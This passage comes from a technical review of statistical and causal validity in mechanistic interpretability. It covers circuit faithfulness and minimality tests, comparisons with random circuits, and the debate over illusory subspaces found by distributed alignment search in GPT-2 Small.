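The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining network's scores with the full model's scores on the same inputs. If the circuit performs the whole task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which can detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. To find the values expected by chance, they shuffle the full model's scores among the inputs many times and recalculate the measure after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger value than the real pairing.

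A correct circuit could fail this test for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. For example, if the model slightly prefers common names to rare ones, the remaining network might share that preference. Its scores would then rise and fall with the full model's, even if it could not identify who received the milk.

### Minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still contain parts that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore required every head v in their circuit to make a difference after the removal of some set K of the circuit's other heads. The minimality score is

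|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|,

where F is the average logit difference, as before. The set K is there because of redundancy. If two identical pathways each suffice for the task, removing a head from one of them changes nothing while the other still works. Once K has taken out the other pathway, removing the head ruins the behaviour, so the head counts as necessary.

All 26 heads passed, with scores of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. For most heads, a suitable K came from the head's own class, but some required a more careful choice. The criterion is easy to satisfy because a single favourable K is enough. Wang and colleagues also did not establish what score a useless head would reach after a similar search.

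Shi and colleagues supply such a reference for edges:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average size of the change in score.
2. Restore the edge, and add a random path from the model's input to its output that contains at least one new edge. They call the result an inflated circuit.
3. Remove one of the new edges and record the change again. Because the path was random, they assume that this edge is unnecessary.
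4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to collect 1,000 reference changes, or 10,000 for the two GPT-2 Small circuits.
5. Count how many reference changes are smaller than the change from step 1. If the count is too low to be consistent with a true rate above 90%, declare the original edge unnecessary.
6. Test every edge of the circuit in this way. One unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail.

Testing many edges creates many chances of a false negative. If a circuit had 100 necessary edges and each had an independent 5% chance of looking unnecessary, the circuit would fail 99.4% of the time. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges. In this example, they would test each edge at 0.05%, keeping the chance of wrongly failing the whole circuit below 5%.

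The correction also makes unnecessary edges harder to detect, so a circuit that contains them is more likely to pass. For example, consider a test with only 100 reference changes and an unnecessary edge whose true rate is 80%. Without the correction, the test flags any edge that beats 84 or fewer of the references, and it detects this edge 87% of the time. With the correction for 100 edges, the cut-off falls to 78 and the test detects the edge 35% of the time. If the circuit has no other unnecessary edge, its chance of passing rises from at most 13% to about 65%. With the thousands of references that Shi and colleagues collected, this loss is negligible for an edge at 80%, but not for one just below 90%.

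However many references it uses, the test can still classify an unnecessary edge as necessary. If the edge behaves like the randomly added ones, this happens one time in ten, because that is its chance of being among the most influential tenth of them.

### Removing edges together

Testing edges one at a time, without Wang and colleagues' set K, can produce both false positives and false negatives. When two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing just one has little effect, so both may appear unnecessary and the test may fail a circuit that needs the pair.

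*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the opposite error with a small logical circuit. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the model always outputs x₂. The proposed circuit has three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. It combines their outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 for two equal values and 1 for two different ones. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit outputs x₂, as the model does. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so it would pass a minimality test that removes one part at a time. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves a circuit that still works.

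A circuit may not be the smallest even if no combination of its parts can be removed. In the same example, a part that computes x₁ and another that computes x₁ XOR x₂ together also yield x₂. Neither is enough alone, but the model contains a single part that computes x₂ directly. "Minimal" can therefore mean that no single part can be removed, that no combination of parts can be removed, or that no smaller circuit anywhere in the model would work. Testing parts one at a time supports only the first and weakest claim.

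Checking every subset of a circuit's edges is possible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. This produced 19 circuits small enough to test exhaustively. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. Of the other eight, seven had one to three removable edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 were enough. In the corresponding models without the extra training, the smallest circuit had 68 edges, which gives about 300 billion billion subsets.

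Some mechanisms may have no small set of essential parts. Gao and Gao reported whole populations of attention heads for their labelling task instead of a minimal set, and tested the directions in which those heads write.

### What the strict tests found

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled with Tracr. One of these reports the proportion of x's, and the other reverses a sequence. The induction circuit, from a two-layer transformer, continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, from a four-layer transformer, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function. The indirect object and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 Small.

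| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscored the model | Independence p-value | Minimality | Strict tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | None (always tied) | 1.000 | Pass | 3 |
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | None (always tied) | 1.000 | Pass | 3 |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Pass | 2 |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Pass | 1 |
| Indirect object | 24% | 0.01 | Fail | 0 |
| Greater-than | 7% | below 0.001 | Fail | 0 |

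A tick in the original results table means the circuit passed. According to the caption, a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse every verdict, but a retained null hypothesis counts as a pass in the surrounding text, and the compiled circuits have ticks throughout.

The two compiled circuits have scores identical to the model's, so they never outscore it, and a count of zero wins would have failed them on the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues recognised that the test doesn't apply to ties and recorded a pass without using it. These two circuits therefore give no evidence about how often the test fails a sound circuit.

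The four discovered circuits are all well outside the 40–60% range, but a smaller experiment could have missed the difference. At its observed rate of 24%, the indirect object circuit would pass a 20-input version of the test about 74% of the time.

The induction circuit may also have passed the independence test because the test had low power. With only 40 text sequences, the test could easily miss a real but moderate relationship.

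The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and that result is doubtful. An appendix to the same paper lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal, which contradicts the main results, and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness. They say the test missed these edges because the reference changes were all close to zero, which could make even a trivial edge look important by comparison.

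The two GPT-2 Small circuits failed the minimality test, and both have many surplus edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit stayed as faithful after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect object circuit could lose about 20% with little loss of faithfulness. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

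### Comparison with random circuits

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests pass a circuit only if there is strong evidence for it. For sufficiency, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each had the desired number of edges. To pass at the 5% level, the candidate must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. A circuit that beats random ones exactly 90% of the time in the long run passes only 2.4% of the time, so false positives are rare. But a circuit with a long-run rate of 95% satisfies the claim being tested and still passes only 44% of the time. One with a rate of 99% almost always passes.

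The test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. If they are the same size as the candidate, most will lack a complete route for the relevant information, so a candidate with only part of the mechanism may be more faithful than nearly all of them. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

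These percentages don't rank the circuits by quality. A random circuit that happens to contain the whole candidate should be about as faithful as the candidate, and this happens more often when the candidate is small. If every edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain a 10-edge candidate about 35% of the time and a 50-edge candidate about 0.5% of the time. The 10-edge candidate could therefore fail a test that required it to beat 90% of such circuits, even if it were exactly right. Shi and colleagues suggest lowering the required share to account for this, here to about 65%.

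The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came only from edges outside the candidate. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could include the candidate's own edges.

In the same test, removing either the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the removed activations were replaced with activations from an altered prompt, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

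### Random comparisons in later work

Comparison with random circuits has since become a common check, and it sometimes exposes a failure. *TinySQL* (2025) studies small models that translate questions into database queries. One method of extracting circuits, based on mean ablation, produced smaller circuits that worked about as well as random ones of the same size, so *TinySQL* leaves them out of its main results.

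*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies circuits for distinguishing living things from objects, adds a test that ablates edges in order of rank. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, even though the circuits sufficient for the task were often large. A circuit can evidently have a small core that is necessary for the behaviour and still need many other edges to reproduce it.

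Some studies use too few random circuits to support a significance claim. If a candidate circuit beats all n of them, the p-value is qⁿ, where q is the share of random circuits the test requires it to beat. With q at 90%, getting below 5% takes at least 29 random circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the sufficiency test with q at 80% and ten repetitions. If each repetition means one random circuit, even ten wins out of ten give a p-value of about 11%. The paper also describes its circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the test measures how often a circuit is more faithful, not by how much.

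In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) looked for circuits by grouping heads that tend to be active on the same inputs. Xu zeroed the heads in each group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. One condition for passing is that at most one of the five random sets raises the loss at least as much as the group does. A group chosen at random would meet that condition one time in three.

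Xu also requires that the loss, the accuracy and the correct token's logit all get worse, and that at least one of them be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average for the random sets. This reduces the chance of a false positive, but five sets give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. In one test, the sets happened to have nearly identical effects on the loss, so the candidate's effect was 36 standard deviations from their average. Xu attributes that figure to the small spread and recommends reading several measures together.

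Xu's four groups of heads from two standard transformers each did more damage to the loss than any of its five random sets. This is better than the rule requires, but any one group would still beat all five sets by chance one time in six. Xu ran each test on 2,000 examples, which makes the measured damage from each set more precise but doesn't make up for the small number of sets. A p-value of 5% from rank alone requires at least 19 random sets.

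The comparison was still strict enough to reject a plausible candidate. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts, Xu found a group of heads that were active together more than chance would explain, but removing the group improved the loss.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Many interpretability projects report no measure of uncertainty. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reviews research by running its code, and applied it to 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. Of these projects, 80% failed a check that requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the key results, along with an explanation of what variation they capture. The share that failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results, was also 80%.

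Neither figure is an estimate for published research, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. All 20 failed the check on uncertainty, as did four of the ten by human researchers. With only ten human projects, a 95% confidence interval for the human failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. A project could pass the check with error bars alone, so the share that included a hypothesis test may be lower than the share that passed.

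## How a subspace can pass a patching test without carrying the information

Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error, but it can't prevent every false positive. Patching along a single direction may change the answer consistently across prompts even though the model never uses that direction to pass on the information. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small while looking for the name-position signal in the indirect object task, and called the effect an interpretability illusion.

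### Learning a direction by gradient descent

The subspace patch described earlier replaces an activation **a** with **a** + (*p′* − *p*)**v**, where *p* = **v**·**a**, *p′* = **v**·**a′**, and **a′** is the same activation on the other prompt. This formula works for any direction **v** of length 1, so a researcher needs a way to choose one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction by gradient descent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a general form of the method that covers subspaces of any size. For a single direction, it amounts to this:

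1. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, and start with an arbitrary direction there.
2. Pick two prompts, and work out which answer the model should give after the patch if the direction carries the information. For a patch into the milk sentence from its reversed version, that answer is John.
3. Patch along the direction and let the rest of the model run.
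4. Adjust the direction slightly to make the predicted answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs of prompts, then test the finished direction on new pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Makelov and colleagues trained on several hundred pairs. In some, both sentences had the names in the same order, so the patch was supposed to leave the answer unchanged.

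The training favours any direction that produces the predicted answers, whatever route the effect takes through the model.

### Two directions that work only in combination

A patch along **v** can change the answer only if the projection onto **v** differs between the two prompts (otherwise *p′* − *p* is zero) and a change along **v** can affect the output. A direction that carries the information meets both conditions, but so can the sum of two unrelated directions, one meeting only the first condition and the other only the second.

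Let **n** be a causally disconnected direction. The two prompts have different projections on it, but no later part of the model responds to it. Let **d** be a dormant direction. Pushing the activation along **d** would change the answer, but both prompts normally have the same projection on it. Suppose that **n** and **d** have length 1 and are at right angles, and combine them:

**v** = (**n** + **d**)/√2.

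Since the prompts don't differ along **d**, the whole difference in projection comes from **n**:

*p′* − *p* = **n**·(**a′** − **a**)/√2.

Multiplying by **v** gives the change that the patch makes to the activation:

½ [**n**·(**a′** − **a**)] (**n** + **d**).

The part of this change along **n** has no effect on the output, but the part along **d** does. The patch therefore uses a difference that the model ignores to change the activation's component along **d**, which normally stays constant. Patching along **n** alone would not affect the output, and patching along **d** alone would not change the activation, because the two projections on **d** are equal.

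The effect is strongest when **v** mixes **n** and **d** equally. If **v** lies at an angle α from **n** towards **d**, the push along **d** is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. Training that maximises the effect of the patch will therefore tend towards this mixture.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a network small enough to check by hand. It multiplies its input *x* by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). It then combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is

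0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*.

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also contains the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but any other value would affect the output.

Now run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in activations from *x′* = 5:

| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
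| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives a change of (2, 2, 0). The third unit still holds the old input, 1. The output is 5 only because the patch set the second unit to 2, a value it never has on a real input.

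The same thing happens for any two inputs *x* and *x′*. The patched units are ((*x* + *x′*)/2, (*x′* − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is (*x′* − *x*) + *x* = *x′*. Patching the third unit and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so testing more inputs could not distinguish them.

Calling one of them an illusion assumes that the three units are the right parts to talk about. Makelov and colleagues point out that one could also describe the hidden layer with rotated axes, one of them along (1, 1, 0)/√2. That axis then carries the input to the output, and the other two are disconnected and dormant. The rotation is harmless in a toy network, but in a real transformer the equivalent rotation would mix an MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that this would make explanations worse, because different components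 tend to do different jobs.

### The layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 Small

Each MLP in GPT-2 Small projects 3,072 hidden units down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues chose the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. The name-position signal can travel past this MLP through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP itself.

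Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and places and a new sentence pattern. Their main measure was the fractional decrease in the logit difference,

1 − (logit difference after the patch)/(logit difference before),

averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, it is 0% if the patch has no effect, 100% if the two names end up level, and more than 100% if the model comes to prefer the wrong name. They also recorded how often the patch flipped the answer. For comparison, they calculated the residual-stream direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, without training on the model's answers.

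| What the patch replaced | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most affects the Name Movers | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference. The derivation explains why patching the single direction had more effect. When all the activations are replaced, the new ones come from a real sentence, so the dormant direction keeps its usual value. Patching only one direction creates a combination of activations that real sentences don't produce.

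The measurements fit this account. Before the patch, the MLP's output hardly differed between the two name orders along the direction that most affects the Name Movers, but after the patch it differed strongly. The learned direction splits into a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75, which is close to an equal mixture, where each would be 0.71. Patching along the remainder alone lowers the logit difference by only 13.5%.

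An experiment with random weights provides stronger evidence. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the activations of a random MLP, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real MLP did. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the direction exists because the MLP sits between heads that write a signal and heads that read it.

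The evidence for the residual-stream direction is stronger. The S-Inhibition heads are the only heads that write differently along it for the two name orders. The direction's cosine similarity with the one that most affects the Name Movers is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Because every earlier layer's contribution at that token passes through the residual stream, no signal can bypass the patch. Even with a subspace of 100 dimensions instead of one, patching the MLP flipped only 13% of answers, while patching the residual stream flipped 89%.

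The same results could also occur if the MLP contained two directions that both carry the signal and whose effects normally cancel. The sum and difference of **n** and **d** would be such a pair, and patching along only one of them would stop their effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. In any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, the hidden activations still reflect the signal and the output weights can nearly always produce the relevant direction, so directions like **n** and **d** should both exist. It would be surprising if all these MLPs contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly.

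### Whether 4.2% counts as a pass

The MLP direction is a false positive only if it passes the test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that it does. They judge a subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy, which reached about 85% in their own work on another language model, Alpaca. By that standard, the MLP direction's 4.2% means that no relevant structure was found. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the dispute is about which measure to use.

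Wu and colleagues also object to the fractional measure. Suppose a model splits all its probability between the right name and the wrong name, and a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The logit difference halves from 0.02 to 0.01, which counts as a 50% effect even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The measure has this weakness, but the example is very different from GPT-2's case. The model's average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. Reducing the difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift, although the right name is still clearly more likely.

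Makelov and colleagues defend the fractional measure by arguing that several heads write and read the signal together, so patching one component may never flip an answer even if that component matters. If the effects are additive, three components that each remove 46.7% of the logit difference would together remove 140%, giving the other answer the higher logit.

Results in the reply support this defence. Wu and colleagues trained directions in individual attention heads of layer 8 and got 0% accuracy for every head. Heads 6 and 10 are S-Inhibition heads, and leaving either out of the full set caused the largest drops in accuracy. Yet accuracy stayed below 20% even with the two together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across heads. Treating the MLP's 4.2% accuracy as proof that it contains nothing relevant would also mean dismissing head 6, which would be a false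 negative.

A head that contributes part of the signal would score above zero on the fractional measure, but so does the MLP direction. Damage can also look like success on this measure, as it can on others based on the logit difference. A patch that merely destroyed the model's information about the names could score nearly 100%. A score above 100% requires the logit difference to reverse, but only on average. The direction that most affects the Name Movers scored 111.5% but flipped fewer than half of the answers.

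Requiring a high interchange intervention accuracy avoids these errors and would have rejected the MLP direction. But a dormant pathway strong enough to flip the answer would still pass, as one does in the toy network with an accuracy of 100%. The MLP result doesn't settle whether this happens in real models.

### Changing a remembered fact

Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects in factual recall. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 pairs of facts that it recalled correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activations and patched along it at the last token of the subject's name. For the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained the direction to make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower.

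Patching along the learned directions very often changed the answer, so these patches can't be rejected for low interchange intervention accuracy. But replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, as in the indirect object task. The difference between the two landmarks' activations also lined up closely with the disconnected part of the direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9) and less closely with the rest (about 0.4).

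Wu and colleagues object instead that each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts. A direction that works for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum only needs to push the model towards "Rome". If that is all it does, it shows only that the patch returns the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. Like any trained method, DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

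In the conference version of their paper, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov and colleagues accept part of this point and say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. They also tested overfitting in the indirect object task by training on sentences with only two names. The directions DAS found worked much better on the training sentences than on new ones. But even on the training sentences, they had little effect in layers far from the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers, so a small dataset doesn't let DAS create a strong effect in every layer.

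The objection seems right about what the recall experiment can establish. The experiment shows that directions the model doesn't use can pass a test on one pair of facts, but requiring success on new pairs would prevent at least some of those errors. The MLP direction in the indirect object task did work on new sentences, but rarely flipped the answer. Neither experiment produced a direction that reliably flipped answers on new examples through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

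### The link to fact editing

The recall patches are closely related to a method for changing a model's knowledge permanently. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits a fact by changing the output weights W of one MLP. The change is a matrix of rank 1, which means that it adds some multiple of one fixed vector to the MLP's output. For a hidden activation **x**, the added output is

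(**b**·**x**)**r**,

where **b** determines how strongly the edit responds to **x**, and **r** is what it adds.

A patch along **v** also adds a multiple of the fixed vector W**v** to the MLP's output, (*p′* − *p*)W**v**. An edit has exactly the same effect as the patch on the activation **a** being patched if **r** = (*p′* − *p*)W**v** and **b**·**a** = 1. Many choices of **b** satisfy the second condition, and ROME's procedure picks the one that changes the MLP's other outputs least.

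The patch acts once, at one token, while the edit stays in the weights and acts at every token. Makelov and colleagues ran both on their pairs of facts and found negligible differences in the model's predictions. They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with an intervention on a single direction whose length could differ from 1. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL.

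In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that rank-1 edits can succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact being edited. Dormant pathways could explain this, because an edit that activates one can work even if the layer didn't contain the fact beforehand. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but a successful edit shouldn't be treated as evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

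### Activations outside their normal range

The MLP direction works by creating activations that the model doesn't have on real sentences, as do some other interventions. Grant and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable if a researcher patches single coordinates often enough. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Only boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes rule this out.

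They then measured three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. The resulting explanations can still be correct, because the shift is harmless to most claims about the model's behaviour if later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved. The shift is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

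Grant and colleagues give an example in which adding the average difference between two classes changes one answer legitimately and another misleadingly. A small network recognises class A when at least one of three hidden units becomes active. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference to two inputs from class B makes the network assign both to class A, so a test that counts changed answers would give a perfect score. However, one input reaches class A through the first unit, as a natural input might, while the other does so only through the third.

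As a partial remedy, they trained DAS with an extra penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the activations are closer to natural ones.

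### How often patches use a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out which successful patches rely on them. Each planted unit takes its input from a later layer and activates only if that input exceeds the highest value seen on any test prompt, so the units stay inactive on ordinary prompts and don't change the model's answers. Switching them off during a patch shows how much of the patch's effect depended on them.

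Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that the models don't normally use. One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three types of pathway, which push individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on new examples got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways. In GPT-2 Small, these patches gave the intended answer on 87–91% of new examples, so patches can have a high success rate while relying mainly on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. For a fourth type, which keeps every unit within its normal range but combines them in an unusual way, only 6–25% of successes got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways.

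The danger depends on how easily DAS can find the normal mechanism. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the three more visible types of planted pathway accounted for at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2 Small, compared with 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Experiments with planted pathways don't measure how often usable ones arise in ordinary training, but they show that DAS will often use one if it exists.

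Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones didn't identify these cases. In the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded legitimately. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers was more useful. In GPT-2 Small, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

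For models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen restricted each later MLP unit to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. They flagged a successful patch if this restriction removed more than the whole logit difference of a typical prompt. In every model and task, they flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches, whether they used ordinary patching, average differences or DAS. All of these interventions acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching, so the result gives no rate for directions inside an MLP, where Makelov and colleagues found their illusion.

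Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main direction in which activations vary. This produced more suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, where the check flagged 49 of 154 successes in the verb task. These are only candidates, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and later layers may compensate when the check restricts a unit. In Pythia-6.9B, the same restricted search succeeded more often, and the check flagged none of its 2,232 successes. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal occupies more than one or two directions.

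Departures from the normal range therefore appear to be common, but standard patches in the residual stream rarely appear to rely on the kind of hidden pathway this check can detect. The check caught 80–94% of the cases that used the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values. If 30% of a model's successful patches relied on such combinations, the check would flag no more than about 0.8% of all successes, which is the highest rate Liu and Chen observed for standard patches.

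## Whether the check for illusory subspaces rejects sound ones

Liu and Chen looked for hidden pathways by restricting later units to their normal range. Makelov and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler check, which uses the model's weights to remove the part of a direction that can't affect the output. If the patch stops working without that part, they treat the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues reply that sound directions also fail this check. If they are right, the check produces false negatives.

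### Removing the part that the next weights ignore

An MLP's hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through its output weights, a matrix W. The nullspace of W contains the directions that W maps to zero, so a change along any of them has no effect. The rowspace contains the directions at right angles to the nullspace. Every direction **v** splits into one part from each:

**v** = **v**_null + **v**_row.

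The check patches along **v**, then along **v**_row, and compares the effects. If the model uses **v** to pass on the information, the second patch should work about as well as the first. If **v** instead combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, **v**_row is the dormant part, and the second patch should have little effect because natural activations hardly differ along it.

These are the results for GPT-2 Small, measured as the decrease in the logit difference:

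| Direction | Whole direction | Rowspace part | Nullspace part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% |
| Direction that most affects the Name Movers | 111.5% | 106.5% | 2.2% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect, with the share of flipped answers falling from 4.2% to 0.2%. For the residual-stream direction, the share falls from 74.8% to 63.1%, so most of the effect remains.

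Makelov and colleagues found the same contrast with 100-dimensional subspaces. They split each of the 100 directions in two and patched all 200 parts together, so that both parts took their values from the same real sentence. This prevented a difference along an ignored direction from causing a change along a used one. The effect of the MLP patch fell from 62% to 17%, while that of the residual-stream patch rose from 190% to 200%. In factual recall, patching along the rowspace part alone removed the effect of the learned directions. With the same restriction, the approximations to ROME edits achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

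The comparison uses slightly different tests for the MLP and the residual stream. For the MLP, the nullspace follows from the weights alone. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that don't affect where the three Name Movers attend. If they had included every later attention head, the rowspace would have covered the whole residual stream, and the check would have passed any direction. The residual-stream result therefore depends on the earlier finding that these three heads matter most. This substitute for a nullspace is also imperfect, since patching the part that should have no effect still lowered the logit difference by 13.9%.

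### The argument that sound directions also fail

Wu and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Real inputs produce only some of the activations a layer could have. In the toy network with three hidden units, they produce only activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*).
2. Nothing forces this variation to avoid the directions that the next weights ignore.
3. A direction that correctly represents the information can therefore lie partly in the nullspace.
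4. Removing the nullspace part weakens the patch, so the check classifies a sound direction as illusory.

The premise that activations vary in ignored directions is hardly in dispute, because the explanation of the illusion depends on it. It also seems right that a sound direction can have a component in the nullspace. The last step, that removing that component must weaken a sound patch, is doubtful. Wu and colleagues support it with a calculation in the toy network.

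### The counterexample

The toy network's output weights are (0, 2, 1). Its third unit carries the input to the output, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as the obvious sound direction. But the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is not at right angles to the nullspace. It splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2),

where the first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0.

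When *x* = 1 and the patched activations come from *x′* = 5, patching the third unit gives 5, as it should. For the rowspace part, the projections of the two activations differ by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying this by (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives a change of (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the original patch's effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the check would reject the sound direction. Since patching one unit is ordinary activation patching, rejecting it would also cast doubt on much simpler experiments.

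They don't report the same calculation for the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its rowspace part is (0, 0.57, 0.28), and patching along that part gives 2.6, or 40% of the original effect. This percentage is higher than the sound direction's, so any threshold on it that accepts the sound direction would also accept the illusory one.

However, this is not how the original check works. The patching formula, which adds (*p′* − *p*)**v**, replaces a coordinate completely only if **v** has length 1. With a vector of length ρ, it moves the activation only ρ² of the way. The rowspace part of the third unit has length 0.45, and 0.45² is 20%. For the illusory direction the length is 0.63, which gives 40%. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line spanned by the rowspace part, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1 first:

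| Patch from *x′* = 5 into *x* = 1 | Output for the third unit | Output for the illusory direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Rowspace part, not rescaled | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Rowspace part, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

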